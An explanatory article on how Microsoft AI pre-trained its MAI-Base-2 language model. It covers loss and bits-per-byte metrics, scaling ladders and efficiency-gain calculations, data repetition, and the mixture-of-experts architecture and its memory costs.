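# How Microsoft AI pre-trained MAI-Base-2

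## What Microsoft announced, and the background needed to follow it

MAI-Base-2 is a large language model that Microsoft trained in August and September 2026. The company's AI division, Microsoft AI (2026), announced it on 15 October in a technical post, *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network, and uses 80 billion of them for any one piece of text. Training took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips. These figures come from *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, an article about the post in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique.

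Nobody outside Microsoft can use MAI-Base-2 yet, and few people would want to in its present form, because it has gone through only the first stage of training. Microsoft plans to build its next generation of models on it and is already preparing a successor, MAI-Base-3. So the October announcement mostly reported how well the model predicts text it has never seen and how little computation it needed compared with rivals whose parameters anyone can download. On the same day, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told staff that the model also beat the one underneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in private tests. Business Insider reported his remarks, and 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) relayed them in Chinese.

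### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A fixed program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. For its previous base model, MAI-Base-1, Microsoft used a tokenizer from OpenAI with a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. Microsoft's own tokenizers had given somewhat better results, but OpenAI's was compatible with tools the company already had, according to Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

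The network turns the tokens of a text into lists of numbers, combines these with its parameters through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, repeats this over a very large body of text. At each position, the training program compares the probabilities with the token that actually follows, works out which way to move each parameter to make that token more probable, and moves them all a little. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. The main phase for MAI-Base-1 used 30 trillion tokens.

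Engineers count this labour in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common approximation puts training at six FLOPs per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the correction. MAI-Base-1 and MAI-Base-2 need an amendment to that rule because both are mixtures of experts: their layers hold many small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. What counts for the arithmetic is the number of active parameters. MAI-Base-1 has 34.7 billion of those out of 962 billion, so its 30 trillion tokens cost roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. In MAI-Base-2 about one parameter in 35 is active for a given token. All 2.8 trillion still take up memory. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which is a speed. Press reports often mix up the two.)

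Pre-training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. After pre-training MAI-Base-1, Microsoft trained it on another 3.55 trillion tokens with more weight on science, mathematics and code, a phase known as mid-training. Microsoft then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. This produced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

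An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, also known as weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model on a text and measure how well it predicts that text. For its comparisons, Microsoft did this with models from the Chinese families DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and MiMo. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model whose developer sells access to the finished product and keeps the base model private.

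### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The usual measure of a base model is its loss on a held-out set, which is text that the developer has kept out of training. For a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all T positions and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, having seen the ones before it. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes the loss a positive number or zero. Lower is better. Zero would mean that the model had been certain of every token and right every time, which no model can manage on real text because real text is partly unpredictable.

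Suppose a text begins with "The dog" and continues with the three tokens "chased", "the" and "cat". The model assigns "chased" a probability of 1/8, "the" 1/2 and "cat" 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the loss, is 1.39.

Perplexity is e raised to the power L, which expresses the same quantity on another scale. Here it equals 4, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers also call L log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or negative log-likelihood.

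The average loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. With logarithms to base 2, the three predictions have losses of 3, 1 and 2 bits, or 6 in total. If a second tokenizer split "chased" in two, and a model predicted the whole word exactly as well as before, the total would still be 6 bits. But it would be spread over four tokens, so the average loss would drop from 1.39 to 1.04 even though the predictions were no better. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. The phrase takes up 15 bytes, including spaces, so both models score 0.4. In general, bits per byte equals L × T divided by the product of the number of bytes and the natural logarithm of 2.

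These are literal bits of storage. Plain storage uses 8 bits per byte, so the phrase takes up 120 bits, while a compression program that used the model's probabilities would need about 6. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, builds on this idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks most of the varied techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data.

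### Why publish the loss of an unfinished model

Microsoft steers its pre-training by held-out loss, partly for practical reasons, using a set of tests that covers general text, science, mathematics, code and languages other than English. The tests used to rank finished models require a direct answer to a question, often after long reasoning, and a base model has not learned to give one. Measuring loss requires only text. Loss also changes smoothly, so a small improvement in the recipe produces a small fall in loss, while the result of a pass-or-fail test might not change. Microsoft had published such results once before, in June, when Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* gave one set of scores for the finished model and another, in bits per byte, for the base model.

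Loss also isolates the effect of pre-training. A finished model may do well because of its base or its post-training, and benchmark scores do not separate the two. Anyone who wants to know whether larger pre-training runs still help has to look at the base model. Five weeks after Microsoft's post, OpenAI released the loss of 13 of its own base models on held-out text from its internal code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pre-training continues to improve. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to release them because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Microsoft, by contrast, has been trying to show that it can build a frontier model at all, and a good loss is the earliest evidence it can offer.

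That evidence has limits. A loss depends on the text used to measure it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI figures measured on one company's codebase, so they can't be compared directly with results from Microsoft's tests. If some of the held-out text slipped into the training data, the loss will look better than it should. Loss is also an average over tokens. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are routine, so the crucial step may add almost nothing to the total.

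A model's capabilities also depend on what happens after pre-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters by tracking the scores of open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while holding the perplexity of the underlying base model fixed. The scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result changed little whether he computed perplexity on code, web text or a mixture. Ivanov doubts whether the figure carries over to the closed laboratories, and it may well not. But if it is even roughly right, two base models with equal loss could become products with very different capabilities. Microsoft AI concedes something similar about its own base model, writing that the early stages of training "do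 not specify how the model should behave".

### How Microsoft came to train its own models

For several years, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from doing its own research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals a person at most cognitive tasks, and capped the computation it could put into a model. These limits still applied when Suleyman arrived in March 2024 from Inflection, a start-up he had founded, and brought a number of its researchers with him. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, quote Suleyman calling the cap on computation "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

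Microsoft AI released its first general text model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025, while those terms still held. Microsoft trained the model, a mixture of experts, on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips and put it up for public testing on LMArena, a site where users judge models against each other. Microsoft AI's announcement, *Two in-house models in support of our mission*, called it the division's first foundation model trained end to end and promised it for only "certain text use cases" in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant.

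On 28 October 2025 the two companies replaced the agreement. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), a joint statement, sets out the new terms. Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with third parties. A limit on computation still applies only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared that AGI exists, and the companies set that limit well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest.

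So the new terms allowed Microsoft to train frontier models but didn't require it to, and it could have gone on using OpenAI's. They slightly favoured training its own, because they set no limit on computation for models built without OpenAI's intellectual property. A further amendment in spring 2026, which Microsoft announced as a simplification, gave it another reason to do so. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider, so Microsoft's competitors in cloud computing can offer the same models.

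In early November 2025, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, with Karén Simonyan, who had also come from Inflection, as chief scientist. In March 2026, Microsoft gave the Copilot products to a new combined team so that Suleyman could concentrate on building models, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). On 2 June, the company launched seven models, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model. Microsoft built it on MAI-Base-1, which it had pre-trained on about 8,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips.

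Suleyman describes the purpose of this work as self-sufficiency. He used the term with Goldman and Kahn in November 2025, when he said it would take several years to achieve, and again at the June launch in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026). Two months before the launch, he said in an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026) that Microsoft should reach the state of the art in text, image and audio models by 2027.

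The company has given customers more specific reasons. It trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and in its keynote *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI told developers that they could therefore trust where the model's data came from. It also argued that owning everything from the chip to the model lets it tune each part to the others, and lets customers adapt the model to their own work. Ali Farhadi, who now heads the superintelligence team, puts more weight on cost. He told GeekWire that the next contests in AI will be over price, reliability and specialisation, and that for much office work a narrower model of equal quality at a fraction of the price is "a no-brainer". Asked about AGI, he said he did not understand what the term means. His team nonetheless works almost entirely on its own frontier models, and a base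 model with 2.8 trillion parameters is not narrow. The two aims are compatible if Microsoft makes the smaller models from the large one, but Farhadi's emphasis still differs from Suleyman's.

People inside the company also disagree about the method. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, was in a group of about 50 people whom the company moved from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI in early September 2026, during the MAI-Base-2 run. Langford (2026), in *The End of AI Frontiers*, describes the leadership's core philosophy as scaling, "and aggressively not research", and considers it incompatible with how his group worked. This is one unhappy participant's account of a reorganisation. Langford also concedes that bigger models predict better and that, for a business, the returns to scale are far more predictable than the returns to research.

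## How small models decide and predict the large one

A run of 38 days on 16,000 chips is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so Microsoft AI settles most questions about a large model by training small ones. It has found that the apparent benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as runs get larger, so it tries each change at several sizes and looks at the trend. It calls the series of test models a scaling ladder, in which each model is a rung.

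Microsoft counts "scientific scaling" among the three things that mattered most to MAI-Base-2's success, according to IT之家's *微软完成 SOTA 基模 MAI-Base-2 预训练，性能强于所有参测开源权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news item on the October announcement. The June report on MAI-Thinking-1 explains the procedure in detail, with numbers from the ladder that led to MAI-Base-1.

### One setting fixes the whole network

On Microsoft's ladder, the number of layers in a model determines every other design choice, including how wide the layers are (how many numbers represent each token) and how large the experts are. If a team made these choices separately for each rung and a larger model did unexpectedly well, nobody could tell whether its size or its better proportions had helped.

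The layers come in groups of six, so the number of layers, n, must be a multiple of six. In each group, five layers let a token draw only on the text shortly before it, and one lets it draw on everything before it. The width is 256n/3, which gives 1,024 for a network of 12 layers and 6,656 for one of 78. The width also determines the size of the experts, because an expert layer first compresses each token's numbers to half the width and each expert then expands the result threefold. On every rung, an expert layer has 512 experts and sends each token to eight of them.

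| Rung | Width | Active parameters | Total parameters | FLOPs at 100 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L12 | 1,024 | 365 million | 3.9 billion | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| L18 | 1,536 | 760 million | 13 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| L24 | 2,048 | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| L30 | 2,560 | 2.6 billion | 58 billion | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| L36 | 3,072 | 4.0 billion | 100 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ |
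| L42 | 3,584 | 6.1 billion | 159 billion | 2.2 × 10²² |
| L66 | 5,632 | 21.7 billion | 615 billion | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| L78 | 6,656 | 35.6 billion | 1,015 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ |

The number in each rung's name is its layer count, and the last column uses the rule of six FLOPs per active parameter per token. MAI-Base-1 differs from L78 only in the dimensions of its experts, which Microsoft changed because the software that moves tokens between chips needs a compressed width divisible by 512.

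In any one experiment, every rung trains on the same number of tokens per active parameter, so compute grows with the square of the number of active parameters. L30 has seven times as many active parameters as L12, trains on seven times as many tokens and uses about 50 times as much compute. The four smallest rungs together use only about a thousandth as much compute as the main phase of MAI-Base-1, so Microsoft can train a new set for each serious proposal.

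Most architecture experiments use 100 to 200 training tokens per active parameter. Microsoft places this near the "Chinchilla optimum" (named after a 2022 model), the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. The main runs use 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run once people are using it. MAI-Base-1 used about 865. The experiments therefore differ from the final run in tokens per parameter as well as in model size, and the design that works best in them might not work best in the final run.

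### From losses to an efficiency gain

Microsoft measures the loss of each rung on nearly 40 held-out tests and combines the results into one number. Code counts for half of it, mathematics for 17.5%, the other sciences and engineering for another 17.5%, general knowledge for 10% and languages other than English for 5%. With these weights, a change that helps code and slightly harms French will usually count as an improvement.

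The next step is to fit a curve to the rungs of the current recipe, the baseline:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute and E is the loss that would remain however much compute Microsoft used. A sets the size of the removable part of the loss, and α sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss falls predictably as models, datasets and compute grow, following a power law that is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Because the formula here includes a floor E, the straight line describes L − E, the loss above the floor.

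The curve lets Microsoft translate a difference in loss into a difference in cost. Suppose a candidate recipe reaches loss L′ with compute C′. The baseline would reach the same loss at the compute where its curve passes through L′. Dividing the baseline's compute by the candidate's gives the efficiency gain:

gain = ((L′ − E)/A)^(−1/α) / C′

A gain of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30% more compute to match the candidate. Microsoft calculates the gain at several compute budgets and looks for improvements that persist or grow as the budget rises. An accepted change becomes part of the baseline, and the next candidate has to beat the new baseline's curve. MAI-Base-1 was the fifth major generation of the design.

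Microsoft usually measures training compute in FLOPs, regardless of how fast the chips perform them. Engineers have spent years speeding up established designs, so comparing training times would make a new design with an unoptimized first implementation look worse than it is. But Microsoft also has to train its next model with the software it has, so it calculates a second gain using training time in place of C.

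### Two decisions about experts

Microsoft trained separate ladders with 256, 512 and 1,024 experts per layer. Each token went to eight experts in every case, so the additional experts took up memory but added little arithmetic. Compared with 256 experts, the gain in FLOPs was 1.19 with 512 and 1.35 with 1,024. With 1,024 experts, the gain was 1.41 on general knowledge but only 1.13 on languages other than English. Microsoft still chose 512, citing the cost of training and running the model, and left the larger number for future work.

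Microsoft also compared different placements of the experts. In MAI-Base-1, expert layers alternate with dense layers, in which every parameter processes every token. The more common design has experts in every layer. Microsoft tested two versions of this common design on the rungs from L12 to L30, with 384 experts per layer and a similar ratio of total to active parameters.

| Layout, compared with alternating layers | Gain in FLOPs | Gain in time |
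|---|---|---|
| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| The same, with one expert that processes every token | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The better version with experts in every layer was 3% more efficient in theory, but the alternating layout would have reached the same loss in 82% of the time, so Microsoft kept it for MAI-Base-1. That choice depended on the software available then. For MAI-Base-2, Microsoft made its expert layers run faster and then put experts in every layer, as Le Monde Informatique reported. If the company had looked only at time, it might have dropped a design that was slower but otherwise about as good as its own.

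Microsoft also used the ladder to check training settings such as dropout, which randomly switches off part of a layer's output.

### The same measure applied to other companies' models

Microsoft cannot easily train a ladder with a competitor's recipe. It has only the competitor's finished model as a reference, with one loss and an estimate of the compute used to train it, so the curve has to come from Microsoft's own ladder. The efficiency gain is the reference model's compute divided by the compute at which the curve reaches that model's loss.

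Here is an invented example. Suppose a laboratory's ladder gives the curve

L = 0.30 + 0.50 · (C/10²¹)^(−0.10)

and a rival trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs scores 0.551 on the same text. Subtracting the floor leaves 0.251, and dividing by 0.50 gives 0.502. Raising that to the power −10 gives about 984, so the laboratory's recipe would reach the rival's loss with 9.8 × 10²³ FLOPs. The gain is about 10.

If the rival had scored 0.540, the same steps would give 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and a gain of about 6.5. A 2% difference in loss therefore cuts the gain by more than a third. This is partly because 2% of the whole loss is more than 4% of the loss above the floor, and partly because α is 0.10, so a 1% change in the loss above the floor changes the required compute by about 10%.

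This sensitivity also makes small gains on the ladder hard to distinguish from chance. Near the same point on the invented curve, a gain of 1.03 corresponds to a loss difference of just over 0.1%, and two runs of the same recipe with different random starting values could easily differ by that much. A gain of 1.35 corresponds to about 1.4%, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The multiplier also depends on which text the models are tested on. The start-up Magic fitted a curve to its own recipe and calculated multipliers over open-weight models in the same way. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports a 15-fold advantage over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on held-out mathematical reasoning and a 35-fold advantage on another held-out set. Microsoft's multiplier for MAI-Base-2 over DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base also varies with the test, from 4.2 to 12.3. On the invented curve, a difference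 of only about 5% in loss would produce a threefold spread like this. A multiplier therefore needs to be reported with the name of the test, because a single figure for a whole model hides this variation.

### Repeating data on the small rungs

The best training text is scarce, so a long run has to use some of it several times. Microsoft had only about 300 billion tokens of mathematics, so it repeated them in training MAI-Base-1, using each about five times on average. A small rung needs so little text that it may not repeat any. At 100 tokens per active parameter, L12 trains on 36.5 billion tokens. With MAI-Base-1's mixture, about 2 billion of these would be mathematics, less than 1% of the supply.

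That makes a small but excellent source look better than it will turn out to be. The experimenter sees what the source contributes on a first pass and gives it a large share of the mixture. In the final run, the model therefore reads the same pages many times. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that, for web text, the first few passes are almost as good as new data and later ones add little. With enough passes the model starts to overfit, meaning it memorises particular documents at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text.

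Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, give a scaling law that separates these effects. Without a further term for averaging several models, it reads

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P · (R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes over them. The second term is the penalty for a small model and the third the penalty for having seen few tokens. The last term is the penalty for overfitting. When R is 1, this term is zero whatever the size of the model. So a ladder without repetition gives no information about P, δ or κ, and more rungs of the same kind would not help. The penalty appears only in the large run, where it costs the most, since it grows with the number of passes and with the size of the model.

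The remedy is to shrink the supply of text along with the model. L12 trains on 36.5 billion tokens, about one 820th of the 30 trillion in the main run. If the experimenter keeps only one 820th of every source, the small run repeats each source as often as the large run would. It would train five times on about 365 million tokens of mathematics. Microsoft AI already cut its sources this way when it used the ladder to test datasets for MAI-Base-1. For MAI-Base-2, the small rungs repeat data as often as the final run does.

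A small model and a large one can repeat their data equally often and still incur different overfitting penalties. In the formula of Vegesna and colleagues, overfitting also depends on the number of parameters relative to the number of distinct tokens. With the same number of passes, a rung at 100 tokens per parameter has far fewer distinct tokens per parameter than a final run at 865, so it may overfit more. If γ differs from 1, the penalty also changes with model size even when both ratios stay fixed. The experimenter still has to train several rungs and follow the trend, but equal repetition at least makes the effect measurable.

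### How accurate the forecasts are

Once Microsoft AI has settled on a recipe, the same curve can predict the full-size model's loss. A large run that ends above its predicted loss probably has something wrong with it, so it would be useful to know how accurate these predictions are. For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI published the training loss over all 30 trillion tokens without a forecast to compare it with, so readers can judge the ladder only by the decisions it led to.

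The evidence on scaling laws in general is better. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024) collected the losses of 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. It measured each law's error as the gap between the predicted and observed loss of a large model, as a share of the observed loss. According to MIT News, the researchers concluded that an error of about 4% is the best anyone can expect, because of random variation between runs, and that predictions with an error of up to 20% can still be useful for making decisions.

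An error of 4% is small enough to tell a promising plan from a hopeless one, but too large for calculating an efficiency gain well. On the invented curve, an error of 4% in either direction would put the gain of 10 anywhere between about 4 and 24. Microsoft's errors may well be smaller, since its rungs share one design, one set of tests and one body of software, whereas the published models came from many different projects. Comparing two recipes is also easier than forecasting, because some of the error affects both recipes equally and cancels out.

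### Where extrapolation fails

Engineers often have to rely on experience here. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, presents much of its advice as tacit knowledge from training models, some of which theory does not yet explain well. Still, some of the ways a ladder can mislead are clear enough.

A curve with three unknowns will pass exactly through almost any three plausible points, so three rungs provide no check on it, and four provide only one. For example, the curve 0.20 + 0.60 · (C/10²¹)^(−0.08) has a lower floor and a slower decline than the invented curve used earlier, but the two differ by less than 0.3% at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs. Nobody could choose between them from three noisy runs. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the new curve predicts a loss 2.4% lower, which would take about 85% more compute to reach on the earlier curve.

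Magic's published points illustrate the difficulty. Four of its runs, labeled by compute from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOPs, scored 0.890, 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587 bits per byte on mathematical reasoning. Successive tenfold increases in compute therefore lowered the loss by 0.120, 0.123 and 0.060. On a curve of this form, each drop should be the same fraction of the one before it. If the labels are accurate, these points don't closely fit any such curve, and the projection beyond the largest run depends heavily on the fitting method.

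Microsoft's comparison of expert layouts used four rungs, and at the usual 100 to 200 tokens per parameter the largest would have needed roughly 800 to 1,500 times less compute than MAI-Base-1. The results also show some scatter. The baseline's own rungs do not all have a gain of exactly 1, because Microsoft compares each with the curve through all of them. The researchers in the MIT News article found that using losses from partway through each run improves the predictions, and collecting them takes almost no extra compute. Researchers must still choose how to fit the points, and *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) shows that the form of the equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change the conclusion. Published studies disagree even on the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

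A choice may also fit the ladder too well. While looking for a data mixture, Microsoft trained several thousand small models, with between 760 million and 4 billion active parameters, and scored them all with the same weighted sum of tests. With so many models, the best mixture's score probably owed something to luck and to the peculiarities of those tests and model sizes. To make the final choice, Microsoft trained models on a few leading mixtures with about 2.8 times as much compute as in the search, and the same mixture remained the best. This makes luck a less likely explanation, but the increase in compute was small compared with the increase needed to reach the main run.

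Microsoft had already seen the ranking of two data mixtures reverse at a larger scale. For an earlier generation of models, it prepared one mixture with about 50% code and another with much more science and mathematics. The science mixture did better on held-out science in small runs, as intended. Microsoft then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, changing nothing else. The model trained on the science mixture led at first, but the one trained on more code overtook it midway through training and ended up better at predicting science.

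Microsoft AI traced the reversal to two sources with excellent scientific content but many near-duplicates and little variety. They made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture. Microsoft hypothesizes that the smaller model learned a lot from these sources, while the larger one soon had nothing new to learn from them. By the six-FLOPs rule, the two large runs together used almost nine-tenths as much compute as the main phase of MAI-Base-1, so few developers have the compute to learn this way. Afterwards, Microsoft gave more weight to how a mixture's loss changes with scale and less to its rank at any one size. Developers can use a ladder to anticipate a crossing if the gap between two recipes narrows from rung to rung, but not if the narrowing begins above the top rung.

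All of this concerns loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Forecasts of performance on particular tasks are less dependable than forecasts of loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines existing data on these task forecasts, which are complicated by abilities that appear only in larger models and by tasks on which larger models do worse.

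One way to narrow the gap is to predict in two steps. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI trained small models of several sizes and used them to predict a larger model's loss on a specific task from its size and training data. They then predicted its score on the task from that loss, because the usual power laws for loss do not accurately describe task performance. Microsoft AI calls finding the measures that best predict later performance "a fundamental open challenge".

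## The network and the machines that trained it

MAI-Base-1 has 78 layers, and every token passes through all of them in order. A token enters each layer as a list of 6,656 numbers. The first half of the layer, attention, adds information from earlier tokens to this list. The second half, the feed-forward part, transforms each token's list separately. The feed-forward part contains experts in 39 of MAI-Base-1's layers and a single dense network in the other 39, whereas MAI-Base-2 has experts in every layer.

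### One token in an expert layer

In an expert layer of MAI-Base-1, as Microsoft AI describes it, a small matrix called the router multiplies the token's list and produces 512 scores, one for each expert. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The software keeps the eight experts with the highest scores and ignores the other 504. Meanwhile, another matrix compresses the token's list from 6,656 numbers to 3,072. Each of the eight experts transforms the compressed list, the layer adds up the results in proportion to the weights, and a last matrix expands the sum to 6,656 numbers again. In symbols,

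y = U · Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(D·x), with g = softmax(R·x)

Here x is the token's list, R is the router, D is the matrix that compresses, and U is the matrix that expands. Eᵢ is expert i, gᵢ is its weight, and the sum runs over the eight chosen experts. The router uses the full list x, so compression does not affect the choice of experts.

The experts specialize during training without anyone assigning them subjects. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so if an expert happens to reduce the loss on some kind of token, the router tends to send it more tokens of that kind, and the expert improves further.

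Each expert is a small network of its own. Its first matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 10,240, a simple function merges these in pairs into 5,120, and its second matrix turns those back into 3,072. That comes to 47 million parameters. Multiplying out the other published dimensions in the same way accounts for the whole model:

| Part of MAI-Base-1 | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
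| Experts | 942.2 billion | 14.7 billion |
| Attention | 11.7 billion | 11.7 billion |
| Dense networks | 5.2 billion | 5.2 billion |
| Routers, compression and expansion | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Table of token representations | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Total | 962 billion | 34.7 billion |

So experts hold 98% of the parameters, but more than half of the arithmetic for any one token happens outside them.

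Some designs add a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's scores. The layer adds this expert's output to y. MAI-Base-1 has no shared expert. Microsoft AI found that one helped little or not at all when expert layers alternated with dense ones, presumably because the dense layers already process every token. Networks with experts in every layer relied on it much more, so MAI-Base-2 has one.

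### Local and global attention

For attention, a layer calculates lists of 128 numbers, called queries, keys and values, from each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and averages those tokens' values, giving more weight to the closest matches. The layer does this in parallel in units called heads. Each layer of MAI-Base-1 has 80 query heads but only eight key-value heads, so ten query heads share each set of keys and values.

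Attention compares each token with every token before it, so the computation grows steeply with the length of the text. MAI-Base-1 therefore limits five layers in every six to the latest 512 tokens. In the main training phase, sequences were 16,384 tokens long, so a token had about 8,000 tokens before it on average. At that length, attention's comparisons add roughly 8% to the usual count of six FLOPs per active parameter. If all 78 layers were global, they would add about 38%. But in the last stage of mid-training, when sequences were 262,144 tokens long, the comparisons in the 13 global layers alone took about as much arithmetic as all the parameters did.

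Local layers also save memory when the model is in use. The server stores the keys and values of the text so far to avoid recalculating them for each new token, and a local layer needs only those of the last 512 tokens. For a text of 262,144 tokens, MAI-Base-1's global layers would store about 7 billion numbers and its 65 local layers about 70 million.

This probably explains another change in MAI-Base-2, which has more key-value heads in its local-attention layers. With more of these heads, fewer query heads have to share the same keys and values. In a model with MAI-Base-1's dimensions, doubling the number of key-value heads in the local layers would add only about 1% to the keys and values stored for a very long text.

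Marin 535B-A23B, an open model that finished pre-training on 5 November 2026, has a similar arrangement. It has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists three local layers, with a window of 2,048 tokens, for each global one. Four query heads share each key-value head in the local layers, and eight do in the global layers.

### What sparsity saves and costs

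Engineers call a network sparse when each token uses only a small part of it. By the share of active parameters, MAI-Base-2 is sparser than its predecessor and than Marin:

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 535B-A23B | 23 billion | 535 billion | 4.3% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 34.7 billion | 962 billion | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 3.1% |
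| MAI-Base-2 | 80 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2.9% |

Open-weight models have also grown in total parameters and in experts per layer. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters and a handful of experts per layer, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has trillions of parameters and nearly 900 experts per layer (Deng, 2026, *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*). Kimi K3 activates 104 billion parameters for each token, so it does about 30% more arithmetic per token than MAI-Base-2.

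Sparsity reduces the computation needed for training. If every parameter in MAI-Base-2 processed every token, training on the same text would take 35 times as many FLOPs. A dense model with 80 billion parameters would use as many FLOPs per token as MAI-Base-2, but it could store far less knowledge. On Microsoft's ladder, efficiency rose with the number of experts.

The drawbacks are greater memory use, more communication and lower speed. Chips must hold all the experts in memory, although most are irrelevant to any given token, and tokens must be sent to the experts that process them. NVIDIA points out that the same problem arises when people use the model, because the chips must keep loading the parameters of whichever experts the router selects. Each expert also learns from less text. In MAI-Base-1, an expert processed on average one token in 64, or about 470 billion of the 30 trillion.

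Microsoft AI tracks utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that training achieves. The third version of MAI-Base-1's design used four of 192 experts and reached 22%. The fourth used eight of 512 and added compression to limit traffic between chips. Utilisation fell to about 16%, partly because compression had made each expert's matrix multiplications smaller. The chips finished them so quickly that the time needed to launch each operation became significant. Faster attention software and lower launch overheads then raised utilisation to 20%.

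The change was still worthwhile. The efficiency gain over the second version rose from 1.40 in the third version to 1.69 in the fourth, an improvement of about 21%. After allowing for the lower utilisation, the gain in training time was about 10%. Microsoft made other changes between those versions, so sparsity doesn't account for all of the gain.

### Spreading the experts over a rack

No single chip can hold a network like this during training. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes for each parameter in a common set-up. The parameter and its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction, take two bytes each, a more precise copy of the parameter takes four, and the optimiser's running averages take eight. Marin therefore needs almost 8 tebibytes before it stores any intermediate results, while an Nvidia B200 chip has 185 gibibytes available.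 By the same count, MAI-Base-2 would need about 45 terabytes, the memory of about 226 of those chips, though its optimiser needs somewhat less memory than the one in Wojdyla's example.

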